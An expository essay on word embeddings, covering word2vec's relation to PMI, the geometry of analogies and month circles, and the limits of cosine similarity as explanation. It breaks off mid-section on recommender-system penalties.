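# Word embeddings and other unsupervised representations as explanations: what learned similarity can and cannot reveal

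## How word vectors are learned and what they could explain

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector), usually a few hundred long, that a program learns for a word from how people use it in a large body of text, or corpus. The program adjusts the numbers so that words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. It needs no labels, so nobody has to mark *tea* and *coffee* as drinks. Researchers build embeddings of sentences, images and products in much the same way.

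Engineers mostly use these vectors as input to other programs, such as search engines. But people also treat the closeness of two words' vectors as a finding about the program, the texts, or the things the words refer to. How far this interpretation is justified depends a good deal on how the vectors were learned.

### Counting the company a word keeps

The distributional hypothesis is that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed it in 1954, and J. R. Firth gave it its popular form in 1957, that one knows a word by the company it keeps. For example, someone who sees an unknown word only in sentences about bottles, pouring and hangovers will soon have a fair idea of what it means.

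The hypothesis does not define "meaning". *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) distinguishes a weak reading, in which a word's meaning, however defined, correlates with its pattern of use, from a strong reading, in which the pattern of use is the meaning. The strong reading comes from structural linguistics, which defines a word by its relations to other words and leaves out the objects it refers to. On that view, a misspelling that people use exactly like the correct spelling has the same meaning. The weak reading is enough to make embeddings useful in software. Neither reading justifies inferring facts about tea from the way people use the word *tea*.

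To put company into numbers, one counts. Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, since nearly every noun co-occurs with *the*. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with chance:

PMI(w, c) = log ( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) )

Suppose one word has probability 0.05 and another 0.04. If they occurred independently, they would co-occur with probability 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or in about 2 of every 1,000 word pairs. In the corpus they co-occur with probability 0.008, or in 8 of every 1,000 pairs. That is four times as often, so their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means the words co-occur as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they co-occur less often.

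The measure is sensitive to rare words. If a word occurs only once in a million pairs, with a context word that occurs ten times in those pairs, that single chance co-occurrence has a PMI of log 100,000.

### Training word2vec

Most of the later argument about word vectors concerns one method, skip-gram with negative sampling, from the word2vec software that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Goldberg and Levy (2014) found that paper hard to follow, so they derived the method again, more slowly, in *word2vec Explained*.

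Training starts by pairing each word in the corpus with the words in a window around it, say five to either side. With a window of two, *drank* in "the cat drank warm milk" gives the pairs (drank, the), (drank, cat), (drank, warm) and (drank, milk). Very common words carry little information about their neighbours, so the program discards most of their occurrences before it forms any windows. It drops each occurrence of a word of frequency f with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is about 0.00001, so a word that makes up one percent of the text loses about 97 percent of its occurrences. Mikolov and colleagues chose this setting for speed and accuracy, but Goldberg and Levy noticed that it also makes the window reach further across the original sentence, so the words that come out as similar are more often related by topic.

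Each word gets two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is context. Both start out random. The earlier literature did not explain why each word has two, but Goldberg and Levy offer a reason. Words hardly ever appear in their own context, so the pair (dog, dog) should score low. If "dog" had only one vector, the score would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which cannot be negative.

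The score of a pair is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the pair came from the corpus. A score of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05.

If training only raised the scores of real pairs, it would have a useless solution: make all the vectors identical and long, and every pair gets a probability near 1. So for each real pair the program also draws k context words at random and lowers their scores. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 of these negative samples for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw each word in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, simply because that worked best in their tests. For one real pair, training tries to maximise

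log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·n₁) + … + log σ(−w·nₖ)

where w is the centre word's vector, c the context word's vector, and n₁ to nₖ the vectors of the random draws. The program then takes a small step uphill. It adds a little of c to w, in proportion to 1 − σ(w·c), and subtracts a little of each n, in proportion to σ(w·n). It adjusts the context vectors in the same way. Pairs that already have the right score hardly move anything. In their main comparison Mikolov and colleagues ran this over a billion words of news, with a vocabulary of 692,000 and 300 numbers per word. When training ends, researchers usually keep the centre-word vectors and ignore the others.

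The intuition is that words that share contexts get pulled towards the same context vectors, and so towards each other. Goldberg and Levy call this "very hand-wavy", and they answer the question of why the method produces good word vectors with "Good question. We don't really know."

### What the training computes

Later in 2014 the same two researchers had part of an answer. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what score each pair would reach if the vectors had enough entries for every score to vary freely. Take a pair that occurs a times in the corpus and would occur b times by chance. With negative samples drawn by plain frequency, the program also meets it about k × b times as a negative. If x is the pair's score, its share of the total objective is

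a·log σ(x) + k·b·log σ(−x)

and this is largest when e^x = a/(k·b). Taking logarithms gives

w·c = log(a/b) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

For the pair with 8 co-occurrences where 2 are expected by chance, the best score is log 4 with one negative sample and log(8/10), about −0.22, with five. The scores for all pairs form a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Skip-gram approximates this table, which is the PMI table shifted by log k, as the product of two much thinner tables, an operation called factorisation. Linguists had already used PMI tables for years to measure word similarity, and skip-gram compresses the same counts.

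The compression loses a lot of information. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. The full table therefore has about 36 billion cells, while word and context vectors of 1,000 numbers each total about 380 million numbers. With one negative sample per pair, the trained model missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4 percent at 100 dimensions and by 7.4 percent at 1,000. The errors are also uneven, because the objective gives frequent pairs more weight than rare ones.

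Getting closer to the optimum does not necessarily produce better vectors. Levy and Goldberg also used the shifted PMI table directly, with all negative entries set to zero. They justified the zeros by noting that people easily connect "Canada" with "snow" but struggle to think of negative associations such as "Canada" and "desert". This table came within 0.0001 percent of the optimum. On grammatical questions such as "good is to best as smart is to what", it got 47 percent right at best, against 63 percent for skip-gram. The two did about equally well on human ratings of word similarity. Any advantage skip-gram has must therefore come from which parts of the PMI table it keeps.

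*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves that problem for a slightly simplified word2vec that behaves much like the original. The simplified model's target is a close relative of PMI, the difference between the observed and chance rates divided by their average. For the pair above, that is (0.008 − 0.002)/0.005 = 1.2, compared with a PMI of 1.39. The model learns the strongest pattern in the table of these values first, then the next strongest, until it has used all its dimensions. On Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic.

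Their analysis also implies that the individual numbers in a word's vector have no meaning of their own. The training objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so rotating all the vectors together changes the numbers but leaves every score the same.

### Similarity, neighbours and context

People usually compare two words by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and that vector's length, so the cosine stays the same. Cosines range from −1 to 1, and people commonly interpret a high one as closeness in meaning. The words with the highest cosines to a given word are called its nearest neighbours.

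Training sets the scores between centre words and contexts, but the objective does not include the cosine between two centre words. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that the method maximises the dot product of similar words. In practice, *coffee* and *tea* become neighbours because both appear around *cup* and *drink*, whether or not they appear next to each other. *Hot* and *cold* become neighbours for the same reason, so a high cosine does not necessarily mean that two words have the same meaning.

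Differences between vectors carry information too. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for *Spain* from the vector for *Madrid* and adding the vector for *France* gives a vector closer to *Paris* than to any other word. Results like this led people to look for directions in the space along which a single attribute varies, such as gender or social class.

word2vec produces static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word, so *bank* has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The language models behind today's chatbots compute contextual embeddings, a new vector for each occurrence that depends on the surrounding text. They also compute one at every layer of the network, so an analyst who wants "the" embedding of a word has to choose which occurrences and which layer to use. The older theory still has some purchase on these models: *Geometry of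 Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) places its analysis of how next-word prediction organises vectors in the line of work that runs from Levy and Goldberg's result.

For images, researchers usually use a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, such as handwritten digits or photographs of faces. It produces each image from a short internal code, and the space of all possible codes is its latent space. Because the model can turn any code into an image, a researcher can change one coordinate, hold the rest fixed and see how the image changes. Researchers hope that each coordinate, or latent factor, matches one kind of variation in the data, such as the slant of a digit. Whether it does depends on how the model was built and trained.

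### Three things to explain

Early work on what it takes to understand a machine-learning model already used word vectors as an example. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws other information from a trained model. Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, visualisations, local accounts of what a single output depends on, and explanation by example. Lipton uses word2vec to illustrate explanation by example. Mikolov and colleagues examined what their model had learned by listing the nearest neighbours of chosen words, much as a doctor supports a treatment plan by citing similar cases. Visualisations usually rely on t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions so that close items tend to stay close. Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be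 plausible but misleading, and asks anyone who offers one to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

An embedding can be used to explain the model, the data or the world. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the same distinction for models that predict a label. They define a phenomenon as a process in the real world, data as observations of it, and a model as a mathematical object that an algorithm fits to the data. They criticize interpretability research for conflating auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon. In a simple linear model, the two nearly coincide. When one predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their language grades, the fitted slope of 0.77 directly measures how strongly the grades are associated. A neural network that uses all the available information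 predicts much better (its squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the linear model), but its individual weights don't correspond to anything in the school. In larger networks, a single unit can respond to unrelated things, as one in an image classifier does to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

The inputs a model uses can differ from the variables that are correlated in its data, even when everything works as intended. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They gave it age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then applied two versions of a standard method for dividing the credit for a prediction among inputs. The version that breaks the correlations between inputs gave body mass index no credit, which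 correctly describes the model, since it never used that variable. The version that preserves the correlations gave it some credit, because body mass index is correlated with the other inputs in the data. Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model, while a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any particular model. In their drug-response test, the version that preserves correlations recovered more of the true genes. They could check this only because they had simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the same distinction to compare explanations on US census data.

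Drawing conclusions about the world from patterns in data requires further assumptions. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was in the records because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, and fewer of them died. Anyone who read it as a fact about asthma would have concluded that asthma protects against pneumonia. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that, without additional assumptions, interpreting a model reveals only associations. Good predictions do not remove the need for these assumptions, since two equally accurate models can differ fundamentally in how they work. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that the match between post-hoc explanations and the process that generated the data varies substantially across datasets and models, even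 when average performance looks strong.

The words closest to a given word can change when the model is retrained on a different sample of the same documents. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec repeatedly on 9,729 opinions of the federal appeals court for the US west coast. For each run they drew a new sample of the opinions with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others were left out. The closest words to *pregnancy* were *viability*, *pregnancies* and *abortion* in one run, and *trimester*, *surgery* and *incarceration* in another. No word appeared in the top ten in all seven of the runs they printed.

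Each list correctly describes the model it came from. To explain a larger program that uses the vectors, one would still have to show that the program relies on those similarities, for instance by altering them and watching its output. Neither list reliably describes the court's opinions, because each depends on which opinions happened to be in the sample. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over many samples, which would fix that problem.

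It would not make the list evidence about pregnancy. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, question the common assumption that how often people write about something reflects how often it happens. People rarely write that someone breathes, and they write about murder far out of proportion to how often it happens. Court opinions are skewed further because an uneventful pregnancy seldom gives anyone a reason to appeal.

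## How word counts produce the king and queen analogy and the circle of months

The best-known result about word vectors is that subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word is *queen*. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) repeated this finding from one of Mikolov's earlier papers and built a test to measure how often such arithmetic works.

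Each question in the test has the form "*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?" The program computes *biggest* − *big* + *small* and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Only *smallest* counts as correct, not a synonym. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs for 14 relations and combined them into 19,544 questions. Five of the relations concern facts or meaning, such as countries and their currencies, and nine concern grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. After training on 320 million words, with 640 numbers per word, skip-gram correctly answered 55 percent of the questions about meaning and 59 percent of those about grammar. An older kind of neural language model, which needed about eight weeks of training on the same text, correctly answered 9 and 36 percent. Guessing at random from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would almost never succeed.

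The sum works if *king* differs from *queen* in the same way as *man* differs from *woman*, so that the four vectors form the corners of a parallelogram. Skip-gram's training objective does not require this, since it only scores pairs of words. Levy and Goldberg had shown that these scores approximate a table of PMI values, so an explanation of the parallelogram has to start from that table.

### Words as bundles of attributes

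*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the parallelogram from two assumptions about text. The first is that a word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or common, feminine or masculine, noun or adjective. This idea comes from psychology experiments in which people describe words by listing features. The second is that each of a word's attributes independently affects which other words appear near it. The ratio of two words' observed co-occurrence rate to the rate expected by chance is then a product, with one factor for each attribute.

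A made-up vocabulary of four equally common words is enough to see what follows. Suppose that sharing a rank makes two words co-occur 1.67 times as often as they would by chance, and that differing in rank makes them co-occur 0.33 times as often. Gender has a weaker effect, with factors of 1.245 and 0.755. *King* and *queen* share a rank but differ in gender, so they co-occur 1.67 × 0.755 = 1.26 times as often as by chance. Their PMI is the logarithm of that, 0.23. The full table of PMI values is:

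| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.89 | −1.39 |
| **queen** | 0.23 | 0.73 | −1.39 | −0.89 |
| **man** | −0.89 | −1.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| **woman** | −1.39 | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Because logarithms turn products into sums, every cell is a constant of −0.33, plus or minus 0.81 for rank, plus or minus 0.25 for gender.

The vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that passes a simple test. Each row of the table is multiplied by the list, entry by entry, and the products are added up. If the resulting sums equal the original list times a constant, the list is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. For example, one list gives royal words +1 and common words −1. With this list, the row for *king* gives 0.73 + 0.23 + 0.89 + 1.39 = 3.24, and the row for *man* gives −3.24. The other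 two rows fit the same pattern, so rank is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.24. The list with +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.00. The only other pattern in the table has the same number for every word, so it cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's.

Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate. To get it, scale the eigenvector to length 1, which here turns every entry into plus or minus ½, and multiply by the square root of the eigenvalue. The rank coordinate is ½ × √3.24 = 0.9 and the gender coordinate is ½ × √1.00 = 0.5, with a plus or minus sign according to the word:

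king = (0.9, −0.5), man = (−0.9, −0.5), woman = (−0.9, 0.5)

king − man + woman = (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9, −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = (0.9, 0.5)

*Queen* is royal and feminine, so its vector is also (0.9, 0.5), and the parallelogram is exact.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. For any number d of attributes, and with both values of each attribute equally common, the model gives

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁·a₁(i)·a₁(j) + … + γ_d·a_d(i)·a_d(j)

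where a₁(i) is +1 or −1 depending on whether word i has the first attribute, and γ₁ measures how strongly that attribute affects co-occurrence. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the formula gains terms that depend on each word alone, and the parallelograms remain exact. Eight attributes make 256 possible words and 65,536 cells, yet nine patterns account for the whole table. That is why vectors much shorter than the vocabulary can hold it.

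The logarithm is essential. In the PMI table, the list that multiplies a word's rank by its gender has an eigenvalue of zero. If the vectors are built from the plain ratios instead, the eigenvalue is 0.66, which adds a coordinate in which *king* − *man* + *woman* does not match *queen*. In the four-word example, the error is so large that the sum ends up closer to *king* than to *queen*. Korchinski and colleagues compared the two kinds of table on Wikipedia with Mikolov's test questions, and the logarithms gave better vectors.

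Real vocabularies break the assumptions. *Bank* has more than one meaning, some attributes are probably nested inside others, and most combinations of attributes have no word at all. To study the effect of missing words, Korchinski and colleagues simulated a vocabulary with 12 attributes, deleted 85 percent of the words at random and added noise to the remaining counts. The analogies still worked very well when the vectors had at least 12 numbers.

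The model also explains why the analogy survived when Chiang and colleagues (2020) removed the sentences in which the two words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*, appeared together. In a vocabulary with eight attributes, each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting these pairs changes one of the 256 cells in each row. The gender eigenvector hardly changes, because it depends on all the cells, including those that record how often *king* appears with other masculine and feminine words. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked the corresponding cells in a table from Wikipedia, accuracy fell only slightly. With very long vectors, though, the deletion added noisy patterns that eventually spoiled the analogies.

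Earlier theories derived the parallelogram from other assumptions. Arora and colleagues (2016) modeled text as produced by a random walk through a space of meanings that looks the same in every direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) required that, for any context word, such as *crown*, the ratio between its probability near *king* and its probability near *queen* equal the corresponding ratio for *man* and *woman*. Allen and Hospedales (2019) required *king* and *woman* together to predict much the same surrounding words as *queen* and *man* together.

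Korchinski and colleagues object that a space with no preferred directions would give the PMI table identical eigenvalues, whereas the measured ones vary widely. Such a space also leaves out relations like rank and gender, which correlate with the table's strongest eigenvectors. They object less strongly to the argument from ratios. The parallelogram does follow if the ratios are exactly equal and the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, but this doesn't explain how close to equal the ratios must be or which analogies a shorter vector captures first. In the attribute model, the ratios are equal because of how the attributes combine, and capturing stronger attributes takes fewer dimensions.

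### The excluded input words

Mikolov and colleagues exclude the words in the question when they search for the answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, kept those words in the search. With skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia, the word nearest to the result was then the starting word, the equivalent of *king* in *king* − *man* + *woman*, in 93 percent of cases. In another 5 percent it was the added word, the equivalent of *woman*.

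Later tests found the same effect, though its size varied. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder set of 98,000 questions about 40 relations, and again the starting word was the most common result. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran Mikolov's questions on widely used vectors from Google News. Accuracy dropped from 74 to 21 percent when they allowed input words as answers, which is still far better than Linzen's figures suggest. They also point out that the rule against returning input words produced some famous examples of gender bias. A program completing "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" returns *doctor* if it is allowed to, and *nurse* only because the rule excludes *doctor*.

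Linzen grants that a person who understood the question would skip the input words too. But if the search succeeds only because a programmer excluded the nearest words, its success is poor evidence about where the vectors lie.

Even with the rule in place, some of the successes do not depend on the offset, the difference *woman* − *man* that the sum adds to *king*. Linzen tried ignoring the offset and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour. This was right for 70 percent of plurals, since a noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45 percent of plurals right. Over all the relations, adding the offset scored 60 percent and returning the nearest neighbour scored 24 percent, so the offset contributes a good deal, though less than the 60 percent score suggests, and its contribution varies widely across relations.

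Reversing the questions shows the same problem. *Chicago* to *Illinois* follows the same line through the space as *Illinois* to *Chicago*, so a test of the line alone should give the same score both ways. When the questions were reversed, the score for American cities fell from 69 to 17 percent. This could partly be explained by a state having many cities, but the score for well-known capitals also fell, from 90 to 53 percent, and each country in that list has only one capital.

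Rogers and colleagues found that the method works best when all the words involved are close together. It correctly answered 59 percent of the questions about inflections such as *strong* and *stronger*, 26 percent of those about encyclopaedic facts, and 8 percent of those about derived words such as *argue* and *argument*. They suggest that the offset is usually too short to move the sum out of the starting word's neighbourhood. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) disputes this and attributes the failure to the directions of the offsets, which differ too much from one pair to the next.

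Some algebra supports the second diagnosis. Give every vector length 1. Then the sum lies closer to *queen* than to *king* only if

(woman − man) · (queen − king) > 1 − cos(king, queen)

When the two differences are equally long, this condition requires the cosine between them to be more than 0.5. That is demanding, because two unrelated directions in a space of 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. Two differences with a cosine of 0.3 would be much more similar than expected by chance, but the sum would still return *king*.

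So the experiments refute the exact parallelogram for real word vectors. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that pairs with the same relation differ in partly similar directions. The attribute model would predict roughly this for a noisy vocabulary, in which *queen* can also mean a bee or a rock band. *Analogies minus analogy test* likewise does not conclude from the failed arithmetic that the regularities are missing. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 review, still lists both problems with the test, its tendency to return an input word and its dependence on closeness.

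### Months on a circle and years on a curve

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from attributes with two values, such as rank and gender, to continuous ones, such as the time of year. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using about 2.7 billion words of text, and converted the counts into the close relative of PMI that the simplified word2vec uses. The value for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so March and June have about the same value as September and December. They call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount hardly changes the value.

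The consequences are easiest to see with four seasons. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each season has a value of 1.0 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0.1 with the opposite one. Each row of the table is then the row above it moved along by one place. Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0) for spring, summer, autumn and winter, which is a cosine wave sampled four times a year. The row for spring gives 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, summer gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, autumn gives 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9, and winter gives 0. The result is 0.9 times the original list, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, because it is the same wave one season later and the table looks the same from every season. Scaling the two lists as before gives

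spring = (0.67, 0), summer = (0, 0.67), autumn = (−0.67, 0), winter = (0, −0.67)

and the seasons lie on a circle, in order.

For months, number them m = 1 to 12 and write C(Δ) for the value of two months that are Δ months apart. Multiplying the row for month m by a cosine wave adds up terms of the form C(Δ) × cos(2π(m + Δ)/12). An interval forward and the same interval back have the same C, and

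cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) = 2 cos x cos y

so every such pair adds a multiple of cos(2πm/12), and the whole sum is a multiple of it too. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector whatever the function C may be, and so is the matching sine wave. Waves that complete two, three or more cycles a year are eigenvectors for the same reason. Their eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of C, the numbers that describe how much of each wave C contains.

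The shape of C determines which waves dominate. On Wikipedia it falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. For a wave of frequency k, Karkada and colleagues derive a coordinate whose size is proportional to

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²k²) )

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades. The size shrinks as k grows, so the two waves with one cycle per year have the largest coordinates and place the months on a circle. The next waves lift some months out of the plane and lower others. In three dimensions the circle then resembles the rim of a saddle-shaped potato crisp, which other researchers had already noticed in language models.

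Years in history have a beginning and an end, so their waves need not join up. The slowest waves bend the sequence of years into an open loop, and faster waves add ripples. Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the Wikipedia counts and compared the predicted curve with the vectors for the years 1700 to 2020. The fit was good except for small kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the war years co-occur more often than expected from their dates alone.

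These waves also explain why dates can be recovered from a language model's internal vectors, a result sometimes presented as evidence that language models have a sense of time. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) recovered the dates of events and the positions of places with linear probes, which are fitted weighted sums of a vector's entries. A sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a probe can recover the year from the wave coordinates. Karkada and colleagues did this with plain word vectors, fitting the probe to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and testing it on the rest. A probe for dates can therefore succeed using only the counts of which words occur together.

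To see how far the theory applies to language models, they examined Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They gave it the phrase "The month of the year is" followed by the name of a month, and recorded the internal vector at the last word. The vectors for the months formed a circle, and the same procedure with years produced a rippled curve. The 48 contiguous US states gave patterns that vary slowly across the map, as one would expect if the co-occurrence of two states depended only on the distance between them.

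The agreement is not perfect. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors for reasons unrelated to history. The strongest pattern among the states separated names that Gemma splits in two, such as *West Virginia*, from the others. Karkada and colleagues set that pattern aside before looking for geography. The theory predicts the relative sizes and frequencies of the coordinates in the word vectors, but usually not their absolute size.

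The month of May shows a difference between static and contextual embeddings. Its static vector lies off the circle because *may* is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the plane of the circle. Gemma has the same distortion in every layer when the input is only the word, but when the phrase about months comes first, the distortion fades from layer to layer. The theory does not explain this fading, because it starts from one fixed set of counts per word.

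### Deleting the co-occurrences between months

The derivation of the circle uses the co-occurrences of months with one another, so Karkada and colleagues tried removing them. They describe this as deleting every sentence in which two months co-occur, and they did it by setting the 144 cells for pairs of months to zero, the value for chance. They again excluded May, and with vectors of 1,000 numbers, the remaining months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the month vectors also came close to the deleted values.

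The information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. *Ski* co-occurs more with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. December and January co-occur with many of the same words, so their vectors end up close together even if no cell of the table links them directly. In the mathematical version of this argument, the time of year affects many words, and the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of words affected. The deletion changes a fixed 144 cells out of 625 million and barely changes the eigenvalues.

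Compression also contributes. Vectors long enough to reproduce the table exactly would reproduce its zeros too. Shorter vectors keep only the strongest patterns, and a pattern shared by hundreds of seasonal words is stronger than a small block of zeros.

Karkada and colleagues checked the explanation on a much smaller table, which contained only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without any values for pairs of months. The months came out in the right order, but the order disappeared when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*. They had chosen the seasonal words by their closeness to the month vectors, so these words unsurprisingly carry the signal. However, the reconstruction also improved, though more slowly, as they added random words, which makes it more likely that the signal is spread through the vocabulary.

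The circle reflects how people write about the months, including what they write about skiing and beaches. A corpus written in New Zealand might pair *ski* with *July*, but its months would presumably still form a circle, because a circle only requires that the co-occurrence of two months depend on the interval between them. The vectors match the order of the calendar because writers follow the calendar. The curve bends where writers' other interests, such as the world wars, interfere with this pattern.

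### Whether models use the geometry and keep it

A circle of months in a model's vectors doesn't show that the model uses the circle for anything. The months form a circle in word2vec, although word2vec never has to work out which month comes five months after November. Its training produces a table of vectors, and no later step uses the circle, whereas a language model has later steps that could use it.

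Karkada and colleagues cite other work as evidence that language models use these shapes. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied vector arithmetic on relational tasks, Engels and colleagues (2025) circles in calendar arithmetic, and Gurnee and colleagues (2025) how a model computes when to insert a line break. These findings hold for particular models and tasks. The theory of co-occurrence predicts the shapes equally well whether or not a model uses them.

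Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give a reason to expect the geometry that appears early in training to last until the end. In their analysis, a model that learns to predict the next word also factorises a table of which words ever follow which contexts. In a small example with sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The model learns the strongest patterns first, and the fully trained vectors still reflect them.

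This argument works only if different contexts share next words. Short contexts do, but a passage of several hundred words rarely occurs twice, so the training data contain only one continuation for it. For such data, the theory of neural collapse predicts that long training pushes the vectors for different next words equally far apart, regardless of meaning. The months could then not form a circle, because that requires January to be closer to February than to July.

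*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested the prediction on small artificial languages. In the simplest one, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" always has the answer "red circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight answers, and each of the 800 inputs has its own number so that no input repeats. Under the training objective, "red circle" is no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star". At regular points in training, Zhao and colleagues compared the similarities among the model's vectors with two ideal patterns, one in which similarity depends on how many attributes two inputs share and another in which it depends only on whether they have the same answer.

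Early in training, the vectors matched the pattern of shared attributes, in some models almost perfectly. After 10,000 passes through the data, they had moved towards equal spacing. The largest models matched the pattern most closely early on and later moved closest to equal spacing, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the early structure. The same rise and decline occurred with two languages that were more complicated, one with a sentence template and one with a tree-shaped grammar, though the narrowest models kept more of the structure in the grammar.

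The decline does not happen in every architecture. Zhao and colleagues also analysed a simple model that adds the vectors of the input words, much like an early version of word2vec. When they scaled each sum to length 1, the attribute structure appeared and then was replaced by equal spacing. Without that step, the model kept the structure to the end.

Large language models are usually trained on each text about once, while these small models were trained on the same few hundred or thousand inputs thousands of times. Ordinary text also contains many short contexts with several possible continuations, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how much these help to preserve the geometry. Gemma 2 2B still has its circle of months after full training. In the small models, the tendency towards equal spacing was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could retain the attributes. A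 circle in a middle layer of a language model is therefore weak evidence about the final layer, which is used to predict the next word.

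## Similarity scores between products and between words

The king and queen analogy and the circle of months are patterns among several vectors. Most people who use an embedding want something simpler, a single number for how alike two items are. They usually take the cosine of the two vectors and treat it as a fact about the items. But in one common kind of recommender system, the cosine between two products can change drastically while the recommendations stay exactly the same, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*

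### Products on an arbitrary scale

The system starts from a table X that records which users chose which products, with one row per user and one column per product. It learns two vectors for each product, an input vector and an output vector. A user's vector is the sum of the input vectors of the products the user has chosen. To predict the user's interest in a product, the system takes the dot product of the user's vector and the product's output vector. If the rows of A are the input vectors and the rows of B are the output vectors, the full table of predictions is XABᵀ. After training, people often compare two products by the cosine of the angle between their output vectors.

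Training looks for an A and a B that make the predictions close to X. It also penalises large numbers, so that the model does not simply memorise the table. Engineers use two versions of the penalty:

joint penalty: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

separate penalties: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries of a table, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

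Under the joint penalty, the training objective depends on A and B only through their product ABᵀ. Each column of A and B is one latent dimension. Multiplying a column of A by ten and dividing the same column of B by ten leaves ABᵀ unchanged, so the rescaled model is an equally good solution.

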